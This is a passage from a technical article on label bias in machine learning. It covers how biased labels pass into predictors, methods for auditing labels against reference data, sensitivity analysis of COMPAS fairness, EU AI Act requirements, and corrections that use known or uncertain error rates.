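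The good result at low AUCs depended on the false labels being a small share of the total, so that correct labels from the other group could largely outweigh them. With more errors, Jones and colleagues expect performance to fall for both groups alike, in which case comparing the groups would not reveal the problem.

A model that has learned to rank patients well can still go wrong when a developer chooses the threshold score for raising an alert. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, used about 192,000 mammograms to train and test models that recognise dense breast tissue. They grouped the images either by the maker of the machine, which a model could identify perfectly, or into random thirds, which it could not identify at all. In one group at a time, they relabelled 30% of patients in the second-highest density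 category from dense to not dense. They set the threshold so that the model would wrongly flag 10% of images without dense tissue.

The table shows the share of truly dense images that the model found in the affected group.

| Group with biased labels | Share of all images | No biased labels | Biased training labels, threshold set on original labels | Biased training labels, threshold set on biased labels |
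|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random third | 33% | 91.6% | 91.0% | 82.6% |
| Fujifilm machines | 2.7% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |
| GE machines | 8.3% | 91.4% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| Hologic machines | 89% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |

When the model correctly flags a mislabelled dense image, the result counts as a false alarm under the biased labels. To keep false alarms at 10%, the developer has to raise the threshold, and the model then misses more dense tissue. This did the most damage when Hologic's labels were the biased ones, because its images largely determined the threshold. For the two small groups, most of the loss came from training, where the model learned to give their dense images lower scores. The threshold contributed less because it depended mainly on Hologic's unaffected images.

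When the groups were random thirds, the biased threshold lowered detection to about 83% in all three, although only one had false labels. Stanley and colleagues defined their groups by machine maker instead of by type of patient and tried only one level of bias, so the percentages may not carry over to other settings. But an evaluator should find out which labels a developer used to train the model and which they used to set the threshold.

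### Comparing label bias with missing data and proxies

When Ceccon and colleagues compared label bias with a shortage of examples, they also measured how strongly the other inputs acted as proxies for the group. They trained a model to predict group membership from those inputs and used its AUC as the measure. The table lists all eight combinations they studied, from the strongest proxies to the weakest. The gap is again the difference in the share of positive cases found, averaged over ten runs.

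| Data and grouping | AUC for the group | Gap with unaltered data | Gap with the disadvantaged group removed from training | Gap with 20% of its positive labels flipped | Gap with all of them flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, by sex | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Income, by marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Local crime rates, by race | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
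| Income, by gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Skin conditions, by skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Credit risk, by age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Employment, by race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

In every row, flipping a fifth of the group's positive labels left a gap at least as large as removing the whole group from training did, though some of the differences are within the variation between runs.

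How much flipped labels widened the gap also depended on the proxies. Flipping all the positive labels raised the gap by 0.27 to 0.47 in the four rows with an AUC above 0.9, but by no more than 0.04 in the two rows below 0.7. We would expect this from the inheritance formula, although these experiments used a different measure of bias. Flipped labels also had less effect on the gap when Ceccon and colleagues removed features correlated with gender from the income data.

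The labels may have done considerable harm even where the gap in the last rows is small. In the credit, reoffending and employment data, the share of positive cases that the model found also fell in the advantaged group, because the model could not tell the groups apart well enough to confine the error to one of them.

Ceccon and colleagues conclude from the comparison that even weak label bias can make it preferable to leave a disadvantaged group out of the training data. When 20% of the group's positive labels were flipped, removing the group narrowed the gap in six of the eight combinations. But the improvement was clearly larger than the variation between runs only for income by marital status (0.13, standard deviation 0.06). In the other five, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.11 and could easily be chance. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using the results as an excuse to neglect inclusion,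 and suggest using scarce, carefully labelled data from such groups to test models rather than train them.

A proposed "Data Bias Profile" summarises a dataset's representation, signs of label bias and strength of proxies. In a demonstration, removing the feature most correlated with group membership greatly reduced the disparities for income by marital status, where the proxies were strong, but made almost no difference for employment by race. The profile has no thresholds for acceptable bias, so for now it is useful mainly for comparing datasets.

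### Collecting more data

The inheritance formula describes a model that has learned everything it can from the labels. A model trained on a few dozen examples has not yet reliably learned the pattern of errors in them, so more examples from the same source can increase its bias.

Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, observed this with active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which cases people should label next. Their first experiment used census records labelled by whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, as about a third of the men and a tenth of the women did. They imagined a developer using income as a proxy for something like economic contribution, and simulated that target by changing negative labels to positive for randomly chosen women until women had the same rate of positive labels as men. Five algorithms then started from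 ten labelled people and selected up to 200 more, one at a time. They repeated this on ten random splits of the data.

One of the algorithms was designed to reduce the gap between groups as well as to improve accuracy. Its model was less accurate for women than for men when judged against the simulated target, and the difference grew as data came in. The algorithm still seemed to work when the model was judged against recorded income, because the model was then more accurate for women and the difference shrank. The other four algorithms showed similar patterns.

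The recorded labels were therefore misleading about which group needed help. Nine in ten women were labeled as having a low income, so a model could score well on them by nearly always predicting that label. An algorithm that collects extra data for whichever group has the lower accuracy would have concentrated on men.

The second experiment used 1,471 tweets that 170 crowdworkers had labelled as offensive or not, with about ten labels per tweet. For each tweet, Li and colleagues kept the label from the worker whose accuracy differed most between African American English and other tweets, a deliberate worst case. They used an older set of majority votes as reference labels. As the algorithm collected more labels, the accuracy gap between the dialects approached zero when measured against the workers' labels but widened when measured against the reference labels.

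The reference labels come from the smaller of the two collections in which Sap and colleagues found that annotators more often called tweets in the dialect offensive. Li and colleagues accept that these labels may themselves be somewhat biased and think their results therefore understate the problem.

Choosing between models using biased labels made the results less fair. In both experiments, the algorithm that always selects the cases with the least certain predictions for labeling looked the fairest of the five on the observed labels, but it was the least fair on the simulated target and on the reference labels.

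Parikh and colleagues found the same reversal when they made the labels worse instead of adding more of them. They trained models to outline parts of faces in photographs, after shrinking the outlines for some of the women. When they raised the share of women with shrunken outlines from 50% to 75%, the gap between men and women fell from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points measured against the biased labels, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 measured against the original outlines.

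More training data can increase an ordinary predictor's bias only up to a limit set by the average label, E[Y′|X]. In the income experiment, performance levelled off by about 200 labels. A language model trained to raise its reward, however, can exaggerate a bias beyond what its raters showed. A small pilot model that has not reached the limit may look less biased than the version trained on all the data, so an evaluator should forecast the bias from the formula's full value.

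## Testing labels before training

The inheritance formula gives a forecast only if the evaluator can estimate how much label errors differ between groups. The most direct way is to check a sample of the labels against better reference labels. Other tests need few or no reference labels but depend on stronger assumptions. The table lists five tests in the order an evaluator would normally consider them.

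| Test | What it needs | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling a random sample | A few hundred reference labels per group | The size and direction of a skew | Errors that the reference labels share |
| Comparing annotators | A record of who gave each label, and a small reference set | Which annotators are more biased | How biased the best annotator is |
| Comparing learning curves | A small sample and several candidate labels | Labels that pick out different kinds of people in each group | Cases missed at random |
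| Searching for suspect examples | The training data and a model | Labels that contradict the general pattern | A bias consistent enough for the model to learn |
| Sensitivity analysis | Predictions, labels and a range of plausible errors | Conclusions that a small skew would overturn | Whether the skew exists |

### Relabelling a random sample

The evaluator draws a random sample from each group, regardless of the current labels, and obtains a reference label for every item. For a diagnosis, this might come from a blood test or a specialist's examination. The evaluator then calculates, for each group, the share of true cases that were originally labeled positive and the share of other items that were wrongly labeled positive. The people who relabel the items should not see the original labels and ideally should not know the group either, since annotators in the dialect experiment judged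 tweets differently when they knew the likely dialect.

A sample that is too small will miss a real difference. To tell detection rates p₁ and p₂ apart, an evaluator needs roughly this many true cases in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real difference (80% power). For detection rates of 90% and 75%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2775 / 0.0225, or about 97 true cases per group. The evaluator doesn't know in advance which items are true cases, so they have to be found by random sampling. If true cases make up 20% of each group, finding 97 takes about 485 items per group.

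| Detection rates to tell apart | True cases per group | Random items per group if 20% are true cases | Random items per group if 5% are true cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 29 | 145 | 580 |
| 90% and 75% | 97 | 485 | 1,940 |
| 90% and 85% | 683 | 3,415 | 13,660 |

An audit of a few hundred items can therefore find a large skew but not a small one, and "no significant difference" may only mean that the sample was too small. When true cases are a minority, the same sample is better at detecting differences in false-positive rates. About 388 of the 485 items are not true cases, which is enough to tell a false-positive rate of 2% from one of 6%.

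Checking only the items with a positive label misses every true case labelled negative, even though most of the checks involve a true case. In the disease example, a specialist who re-examined all 180 diagnosed patients in group A and all 120 in group B would confirm every diagnosis. The measured error rate would be zero in both groups, although 20 sick patients in A and 80 in B had negative labels. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the same problem in arrest data. People who reoffend without being caught are all labelled "not rearrested", so reviewing arrests will not find them.

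An evaluator can still sample positives and negatives separately, as long as they scale the results back up. Suppose they examine 200 undiagnosed patients in each group and find 5 sick ones in A and 18 in B. Group A has 820 undiagnosed patients and B has 880, so the estimated totals are about 20 hidden cases in A and 79 in B. Adding the diagnosed patients gives detection rates of about 90% and 60%, which match the true rates in the example.

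The audit's main weakness is that it cannot find errors the two sets of labels share. If the specialists also overlook 50 of the 80 hidden cases in group B, they will count only 150 true cases there, and the doctors' detection rate will look like 80% instead of 60%. A reference label is most useful when it comes from a different process than the original, as with the second measure in the hospital study.

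The evaluator also has to choose which groups to compare. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Zhang and colleagues on chest X-rays labeled "No Finding". The share of wrong labels did not differ significantly by race or sex, but it was higher for patients over 80. An audit that compared only race and sex would have missed the age difference.

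### Comparing annotators with one another

When several people label a dataset, an evaluator may want to know whose labels to trust. The direct method is to get reference labels for items each annotator has labelled, which is expensive if there are many annotators. Dong and colleagues avoid this cost by training a model to imitate each annotator.

A separate model learns from each annotator's labels and picks up that person's habits. All the models then classify the same small reference set, which none of the annotators needs to have seen. For each model, the evaluator calculates the share of true cases it finds in each group, then ranks the annotators by the difference between groups.

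The models need an adjustment first, because a model may give positive labels more or less often than the annotator it imitates. Let c be the number of positive predictions a model makes divided by the number of positive labels its annotator gave to the same items. Under the method's assumptions, the model finds c times the share of true cases that its annotator finds.

Suppose Ann catches 95% of true cases among men and 75% among women, while Bob catches 95% and 85%. Ann is more biased, with a gap of 20 points against Bob's 10. If c is 0.8 for both models, the models' gaps are 16 and 8 points, so Ann still appears more biased. If c were 0.4 for Ann's model and 1 for Bob's, the gaps would be 8 and 10 points, and Bob would wrongly appear more biased. Dong and colleagues therefore set the models' thresholds so that c is about the same for every annotator and group.

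They tested the method on simulated annotators, using four public datasets and 400 reference items per group. They compared it with a common shortcut that needs no reference labels, measuring how often each annotator gives a positive label to each group. The shortcut worked well when annotators simply applied a stricter standard to one group, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.99 with the true ranking, compared with 0.77 to 0.98 for the new method.

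In other simulations, the annotators gave both groups the same share of positive labels but chose the wrong people, for example by misjudging how age affects women's incomes. The shortcut's correlation fell to between 0.04 and 0.48, while the new method's stayed between 0.84 and 0.98. An annotator who knows someone is checking selection rates could produce this pattern deliberately by filling a quota without judging the cases fairly.

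The method is better at ranking annotators than at measuring how biased they are. In the simulations with equal selection rates, it tended to underestimate bias, so even the top-ranked annotator may be more biased than estimated. The mathematical guarantee requires a model of the right form for each annotator, although the method still worked in simulations that did not meet this condition. Dong and colleagues leave tests on human annotators to future work. Real annotators may also label too few items for a model to learn their habits.

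### Comparing how hard each group is to learn

An evaluator with several candidate labels but no reference labels can check whether each candidate selects similar people in different groups. AEquity, a method by Gulamali and colleagues, does this by measuring how much data a model needs to learn the characteristics of the selected members of each group.

1. Draw a small sample with equal numbers from each group, and use one of the candidate labels to divide the people in it into high and low risk.
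2. Take the high-risk members of one group and train an autoencoder on their data. An autoencoder is a network that compresses each person's data into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original.
3. Repeat the training with different numbers of people, and plot the reconstruction error against the sample size. The error usually falls quickly at first and then levels off.
4. Fit a curve to the points and use its second derivative, which measures how sharply it bends, to estimate how many examples the group requires. The result, called AEq, is the base-2 logarithm of that number.
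5. Do the same for the other group, and compare the two values. Then repeat the procedure for the other candidate labels and prefer the one with the smallest difference.

The autoencoder never tries to predict the label. The label matters only because it determines which people count as high risk.

Gulamali and colleagues tested AEquity on the hospital-cost problem that Obermeyer and colleagues had uncovered, using a sample of 1,024 patients, half Black and half White. When predicted total cost determined who was at high risk, AEq differed by 0.47 between Black and White patients (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52). Because AEq is a logarithm, this difference means one group needed about 39% more examples than the other. When the label was the number of active chronic conditions, the difference was not distinguishable from zero (−0.04 to 0.16). Testing with AEquity therefore led to the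 same choice of label as the original study, using about 3% of the data.

The result was less clear for low-risk patients. Differences between Black and White patients remained statistically significant for all three labels, although they were smaller for chronic conditions than for total or avoidable cost. Gulamali and colleagues suggest that the remaining difference could reflect more varied illness among Black patients or a sampling problem.

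AEquity assumes that if a label treats two groups alike, the people it selects from each will be about equally easy for a model to learn. This assumption can fail in both directions. In the disease example, suppose doctors miss sick patients at random within each group. The diagnosed patients in each group are then a random sample of that group's sick patients. If the disease looks the same in both groups, the diagnosed patients will too. AEq would then show no difference among patients with a positive label, even though the labels miss four times as many cases in B.

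A difference in AEq can also appear when the labels are accurate. Gulamali and colleagues applied the method to deaths among participants in a national health survey. AEq differed between Black and White participants by 1.00 for death within one year and by 0.60 for death within five years. They chose five-year mortality as the less biased label. But a death is much harder to overlook than a diagnosis, so wrong labels probably did not cause the gap. Black and White participants may instead have differed in how varied their health was. Changing the label from one-year to five-year mortality also changes the target, which an evaluator should do only if the new target suits the decision.

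Ceccon and colleagues propose another measure that needs no reference labels, the "separation difference", as part of their Data Bias Profile. They train an ordinary predictor and average two comparisons based on its AUC. The first compares how well the predictor ranks positives above negatives within each group. The second compares how often it ranks the advantaged group's positives above the disadvantaged group's negatives with how often it ranks the disadvantaged group's positives above the advantaged group's negatives. The measure should rise if false labels make one group's positives and negatives hard to tell apart.

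When Ceccon and colleagues flipped positive labels in the disadvantaged group, the measure rose on nearly all their datasets, though it barely rose on the COMPAS reoffending data. It can also be high when the labels are correct. If one group truly has a higher rate of the outcome, its positives will tend to outrank the other group's negatives. Ceccon and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data about groups that really differ. AEquity and the separation difference can help auditors choose which labels to check first, but neither can replace the audit.

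### Searching for suspect examples

Other tools look for individual labels that seem wrong, so that a person can check them. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes one of the best known, available as an open-source package called cleanlab.

Confident learning splits the data into several parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the others, so that no model is trained on the labels it predicts. It then sets a threshold for each class. The threshold for "sick", for example, is the average predicted probability of "sick" among patients with that label. If a patient is labeled "healthy" but the predicted probability of "sick" is above the threshold, the method counts the label as a probable error. When a case passes the thresholds for several classes, the method picks the most probable one. It uses the counts to estimate how often each class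 is mislabeled as each of the others, and then removes the most doubtful examples.

Using a separate threshold for each class keeps the method from flagging labels just because the model usually assigns lower probabilities to that class. But Northcutt and colleagues assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. Under this assumption, annotators may often mistake leopards for jaguars, but every leopard is equally likely to be mislabeled. Label bias violates the assumption because the chance of an error also depends on the group or kind of case.

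The disease example shows how misleading the result can be. Suppose the inputs reveal both the disease and the group perfectly. A model trained on the recorded diagnoses then gives sick patients a probability of 0.90 in group A and 0.60 in group B, and gives healthy patients zero. The threshold for "sick" is the average among the 300 diagnosed patients:

(180 × 0.90 + 120 × 0.60) / 300 = 0.78.

The 20 undiagnosed patients in A are above the threshold, so the method flags all of them. The 80 undiagnosed patients in B are below it, so the method flags none. An evaluator would conclude that the labels are worse in group A. Correcting the flagged labels would raise A's recorded rate from 18% to 20% and leave B's at 12%, widening the false difference between the groups from six points to eight.

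Running the method separately for each group would help here. The threshold in group B would fall to 0.60, and the undiagnosed patients would reach it. But this works only because the doctors miss patients in B haphazardly, so that similar patients have conflicting labels. If the doctors instead always overlooked mild disease in B, the model would learn to predict with confidence that patients with mild disease in that group are healthy. The false labels would match its predictions, so the method would not flag them.

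Tools that search for suspect examples are poor at detecting label bias because they flag labels that conflict with what a model has learned from the other labels. The more consistent a bias is, the better the model learns it, and the fewer conflicts there are to flag.

Even ordinary mistakes are hard to find. In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) let each method flag as many items as there were wrong labels, then measured the share of wrong labels it missed. On real mistakes in photograph collections, the versions of confident learning that use cross-validation missed between 17% and 66%. The most reliable method missed between 13% and 35%. It averages a model's predictions over all of training, including the early stages when the model has learned general patterns but not yet memorised individual errors. Pickler and colleagues did not compare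 demographic groups, so these figures do not show how well the methods detect label bias.

#### Tracing a model's mistakes to its training labels

Influence functions start from a model's mistakes and work back to the training examples that contributed most to them. The calculation estimates how the model's error on a test case k would change if training example j had slightly more weight:

influence of j on k = −∇L_k · H⁻¹ · ∇L_j.

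L_j and L_k are the model's errors on the two examples. The gradients (∇) show how each error changes as the model's parameters change. H describes the curvature of the average training error at the trained model's parameters, and its inverse converts a small change in the weight of j into a change in the parameters. A positive result means that training example j makes the mistake on k worse, so j's label may be wrong.

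In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) tested influence functions on images of handwritten fours and nines. They changed the labels of a random 20% of the nines in the training data to "4", then averaged each training image's influence over all the test images that the model misclassified. With a suitable threshold, they found almost 90% of the roughly 1,190 false labels and flagged only 0.4% of the correct ones, or about 40 images.

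They then tested the task of recognising fluid around the lungs in a collection of chest X-rays, relabelling 20% of positive cases as negative. To keep the calculation manageable, they applied it only to the last layer of the network. The false labels again tended to have higher scores, but the evidence was weaker than for the digits.

Finding label bias is harder in practice than in these tests. Jørgensen and colleagues flipped labels at random within a class, so most similar images still had correct labels. They also altered only the training data, so they could use correct test labels to identify the model's mistakes. An evaluator whose test labels have the same bias would start from the wrong mistakes. If the model correctly detects disease in an image that is labelled healthy in the test set, the method counts this as an error and may attribute it to correctly labelled training examples.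 The method is more useful once an evaluator has a small set of reference labels and wants to know which training labels to check next.

#### Measuring the direction of errors in images

In image segmentation, a label is an outline marking which pixels belong to an object, such as a tumour. Counting suspect pixels shows that a model and an annotator disagree, but not whether the annotator tends to draw outlines too small or too large. Parikh and colleagues adapt confident learning to measure this tendency as well.

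They flag pixels where the label conflicts with a confident prediction, and divide their number by the area covered by either the labelled or the predicted object. They then compare the average error rate between groups. A separate directional measure subtracts the pixels the label seems to have left out from those it seems to have wrongly included. If an annotator marks 900 pixels of a tumour and the model confidently predicts those 900 and another 100, the error rate is 10% and the directional measure is −10%, which suggests that the outline is too small.

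Parikh and colleagues tested these measures in the experiment where they had shrunk the face outlines of some women. The estimated error rate for men stayed around 3%. For women it rose from 3.1% with unaltered outlines to 9.3% when a quarter of their outlines were shrunk, and to 15.0% when half were. The directional measure reached −6.1%, so the audit correctly showed that the problem was in the women's outlines and that they were too small.

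However, when all the women's outlines had shrunk, the signals weakened and the directional measure moved back to −2.9%. The model had no normal outlines of women to learn from, so it learned to draw small ones. Parikh and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of auditing without correct labels, and it occurs when an evaluator most needs a warning.

A high score does not prove that the labels are at fault. On photographs of skin lesions, the estimated error rate was 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin before the researchers introduced any bias. The outlines may have been worse for darker skin, but those lesions may also have been harder for the model to recognise. In a set of cell images, the measures barely changed when the researchers gave one group the looser of two annotation styles, which differed in only about 4% of pixels.

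### Asking how much bias would change the conclusion

Sometimes an evaluator cannot get reference labels. A court, for example, cannot find out which defendants committed crimes without being caught. The evaluator can still use sensitivity analysis, which involves working out how large a skew would overturn a conclusion and then judging whether a skew of that size is plausible.

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova treat rearrest as an imperfect record of reoffending. They use α for the share of a group who reoffended without being rearrested. For simplicity, they assume that nobody is arrested by mistake and that the records for Black defendants are accurate, so α is the extra undetected reoffending among white defendants. They also show how to drop the assumption about Black defendants.

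Consider 100 white defendants, of whom 60 have no new arrest. A risk tool rated 15 of those 60 as high risk, so its recorded false-positive rate is 25%. Now suppose that 10 of the 60 did reoffend, which makes α 0.10. If the tool had rated all 10 as high risk, only 5 of the 50 who truly stayed out of trouble were wrongly rated, a rate of 10%. If it had rated all 10 as low risk, the rate is 15 out of 50, or 30%. The true false-positive rate could be anywhere between 10% and 30%. In symbols, if p₀₁ is the share of the group with a high rating and no arrest, and p₀₀ is the share with a low rating and no arrest, then

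(p₀₁ − α) / (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α) ≤ true false-positive rate ≤ p₀₁ / (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α).

Fogliato and colleagues applied this approach to COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had a higher false-positive rate for Black defendants than for white defendants. Defenders of COMPAS replied that Black and white defendants with the same score had similar rearrest rates, and that the false-positive rates differed because rearrest was more common among Black defendants overall.

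The analysis weakens this defence because similar rearrest rates at each score do not guarantee similar rates of reoffending. If an extra 4% of white defendants had reoffended without being rearrested, the score might fail a standard test of whether it means the same for both groups, depending on who those people were. At 7%, it could fail regardless of who they were. In another test, which compared outcomes at each score level, as few as 20 undetected reoffenders could change the result if they all had a score of 8. When the researchers ruled out such extreme clustering, the number rose to only 30.

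Fogliato and colleagues also considered the case where Black and white defendants truly reoffend at the same rate, which would require α to be 0.12. The differences in error rates between the two groups would then be larger than in the recorded data for most ways of dividing the undetected reoffenders between high and low ratings. Equal rates of reoffending would therefore not necessarily make the tool fair.

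Sensitivity analysis can also cast doubt on a finding of unfairness. The researchers used sentencing data from Pennsylvania to build a risk score that appeared to overestimate the risk for white offenders. This apparent overestimate could disappear if 1,001 of the 31,607 white offenders had reoffended without being rearrested, meaning that arrests missed only 6.9% of white reoffenders. A developer who adjusted the score to match arrests might then be correcting an error that did not exist.

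Which group has more missing arrests matters as much as how many are missing. The later study of arrest rates found that, in violent incidents known to the police, Black offenders were less likely to be arrested than white offenders. If the same were true of the people in the Pennsylvania data, the score would overestimate white offenders' risk by even more than the records suggest. An evaluator should therefore run the analysis with missing arrests in one group and then in the other, unless strong evidence shows which group has more.

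The ranges can be too wide to be useful. COMPAS had an AUC of 0.69 for white defendants when judged by rearrest. If α were 0.05, its AUC for reoffending could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76. With an α of 0.12, it could be from 0.51, little better than chance, to 0.84.

Further assumptions can narrow these ranges. In the example of 100 defendants, suppose the tool gives high ratings to half of the people who reoffend, whether or not police catch them. Five of the 10 undetected reoffenders then had high ratings, and the true false-positive rate is exactly 20%. That figure is wrong if people who avoid arrest tend to have short records and low scores. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), which reproduces Fogliato and colleagues' bounds with a more general computer method, warns that unrealistic assumptions can create "a false sense of security". An evaluator should report both the narrower result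 and the range without the extra assumption.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Developers of some AI systems will have a legal duty to look for biased data. The European Union's AI Act sets special rules for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, lending, policing and medicine. Article 10 requires developers of these systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must also take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce such biases.

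Article 10 also requires developers to manage how they collect and label data, and to state their assumptions about what the data is supposed to measure. A developer who used medical cost as a label for medical need would have to state the assumption that cost reflects need. The data must be as free of errors as possible for its intended purpose.

The Act does not specify a test for label bias or an acceptable difference in error rates. Ceccon and colleagues write that the Act leaves "completely undefined" how developers should show they have made enough effort. They offer their Data Bias Profile as a possible form of documentation. A record of a reference-label audit, including the sample size and the smallest difference it could have detected, would be stronger evidence than a count of the people from each group in the data.

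The rules for most high-risk systems were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. The National Law Review reported the change that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duty now applies from December 2, 2027 to systems in areas that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

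## Correcting a predictor when its labels are biased

The best remedy for a biased label is a better label, such as the index of health and cost that replaced pure cost in the hospital algorithm. Developers often can't get better labels for a whole training set, so they try to correct the predictor instead. They can't work out the errors from the recorded labels alone, so every correction relies on outside information, such as how often the labels are wrong in each group or which inputs are relevant to the target. If that information is wrong, the correction can do more harm than the original bias.

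### Known error rates

The simplest case is a developer who knows the error rates from an audit. With c for the probability that a sick person gets a positive label and f for the probability that a healthy person does, a predictor trained on plenty of labels outputs f + (c − f)p for a patient whose true risk is p. The developer can solve for p:

p = (predicted label probability − f) / (c − f).

In the disease example, f is zero, and c is 0.9 in group A and 0.6 in group B. Dividing 18% by 0.9 and 12% by 0.6 gives 20% for both groups, which is the true rate.

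The corrected estimate is accurate only if the detection and false-positive rates are. A developer who believed that doctors catch 70% of cases in B, instead of 60%, would get 0.12 / 0.7, or 17%, and B would still look healthier than A. A small error in the false-positive rate can distort the estimate just as much. If the developer used the right detection rate but assumed a false-positive rate of 2% instead of zero, the formula would give (0.12 − 0.02) / 0.58, which is also 17%.

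An audit can easily be this far off. If it finds 97 true cases in B and doctors had caught 60% of them, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 50% to 70%. The corrected rate for B could then be from 17% to 24%.

The formula also assumes that everyone in a group with the same true condition has the same chance of a wrong label. Suppose doctors in B catch 90% of severe cases and 30% of mild ones, and half the cases are mild, so they still catch 60% overall. A patient with signs of severe disease and a true risk of 90% has an 81% chance of a positive label, and dividing by 0.6 gives an impossible risk of 135%. A patient with signs of mild disease and a true risk of 50% has a 15% chance of a positive label, which the formula corrects to only 25%. A developer can tell that 135% is wrong but could miss the second error, because 25% is a plausible risk.

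#### Building the error rates into training

Developers can also apply the correction while the model is learning, by changing the penalty for each example. Let L₁ be the penalty a prediction would get if the patient were sick, and L₀ the penalty if the patient were healthy. The corrected penalties are

for a positive label: [(1 − f)L₁ − (1 − c)L₀] / (c − f)

for a negative label: [cL₀ − fL₁] / (c − f).

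In group B these penalties are (L₁ − 0.4L₀) / 0.6 and L₀. For a sick patient in that group, the first applies with 60% probability and the second with 40%, so the expected penalty is L₁. Over many patients, the average penalty is therefore the same as if every label were correct.

In *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, Wang, Liu and Levy (2020) used separate error rates for each group in this way. They flipped many training labels in several public datasets, at different rates for different groups, and tested the models on unaltered labels. During training, they required every model to have similar error rates across groups. The gap in the table is the largest percentage-point difference between groups in either the share of positive cases found or the share of negative cases wrongly flagged.

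| Data | Uncorrected | Corrected with the true error rates | Corrected with estimated error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by gender | 76.1% accurate, gap 8.4 | 81.2% accurate, gap 1.5 | 76.0% accurate, gap 1.4 |
| Rearrest, by race and gender | 53.7% accurate, gap 12.9 | 65.7% accurate, gap 0.9 | 58.8% accurate, gap 2.5 |
| Credit risk, by gender | 70.5% accurate, gap 2.7 | 68.5% accurate, gap 11.8 | 71.5% accurate, gap 11.1 |

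The correction usually narrowed the gap, but most of the gain in accuracy on the first two datasets depended on knowing the true rates. The estimated rates came from running confident learning separately on each group. The test suited this method because the flips were random within each group and class, and confident learning works badly when the errors follow a pattern that a model can learn.

On the credit data, the correction quadrupled the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the dataset, with only 1,000 people, was too small. When they applied the method to income data without adding any errors, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 77.0% and the gap grew from 0.5 to 3.5 points, so developers should not use this correction without evidence of bias.

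### Uncertain error rates

A developer who has only a rough idea of the error rates can include that uncertainty in the model. Mikhaeil and colleagues use Bayesian measurement models, which treat the true outcome as unobserved and describe how it produces the recorded label. The developer gives each unknown part of that process a prior, a probability distribution representing what they believe before seeing the data. If the prior puts the detection rate in group B between 50% and 70%, the model's estimate for B will range from roughly 17% to 24%.

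Their diabetes model shows how this can improve on a fixed error rate. In the model, doctors mostly miss mild cases, and they miss more of them among people without health insurance. The researchers set the severity needed for a diagnosis using published estimates that 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of insured ones.

They tested the model on a national health survey that recorded both diagnoses and blood sugar, so they could check its predictions. Ordinary models trained on the diagnoses underestimated everyone's risk, and adding insurance status as an input worsened the underestimate for the uninsured. The measurement model had a mean squared error of 0.010, against 0.014 for the ordinary models and 0.011 for a model trained on the true outcomes. The share of people it classified correctly hardly changed (86.2% against 85.8%), so the benefit was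 mainly in the estimates of risk.

Few developers will have information as good as these published miss rates, which covered the same country and nearly the same years as the survey. No comparable figures exist for crime, and the arrest data can't supply them. In a simulated example that Mikhaeil and colleagues took from Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, a neighbourhood can raise arrests directly through heavier policing (α), or indirectly by raising offending (β), which leads to arrests (γ). Only the total effect, α + βγ, can be estimated from the arrest records. If γ is 0.4, a total of 0.40 could come from policing alone (α = 0.40, β = 0) or partly from more crime (α = 0.32, β = 0.2). More arrest records would make the estimate of the total more precise but would not distinguish between these two cases.

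When the priors were close to the truth, the measurement model predicted offending almost as well as a model trained on the offending itself. When Mikhaeil and colleagues gave it a wrong value for β, its errors again depended on neighbourhood, so a developer should try a range of β values. The researchers also warn that a correction may need to use whether a person belongs to a protected group, which can be unlawful even when it improves accuracy.

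### Leaving features out

A developer who can't estimate any error rate, but suspects that one input is much more closely related to the label than to the target, can sometimes make predictions more accurate by leaving that input out. Suppose that, among people of the same age with the same number of past arrests, those from heavily policed areas are 10 points more likely to be rearrested but only 3 points more likely to reoffend. A model that uses neighbourhood as an input predicts the full 10-point difference, which is 7 too many, while a model without it predicts no difference, which is 3 too few. Leaving neighbourhood out gives the smaller error whenever the true difference is less than half the difference in the labels.

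Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let X be the inputs the model keeps, Z the input in question, and Ŷ the prediction from a model trained on the biased label with both. With errors measured as mean squared error on the target, their result amounts to

error with Z − error without Z = E[Var(Ŷ|X)] − 2E[Cov(Ŷ, Y|X)].

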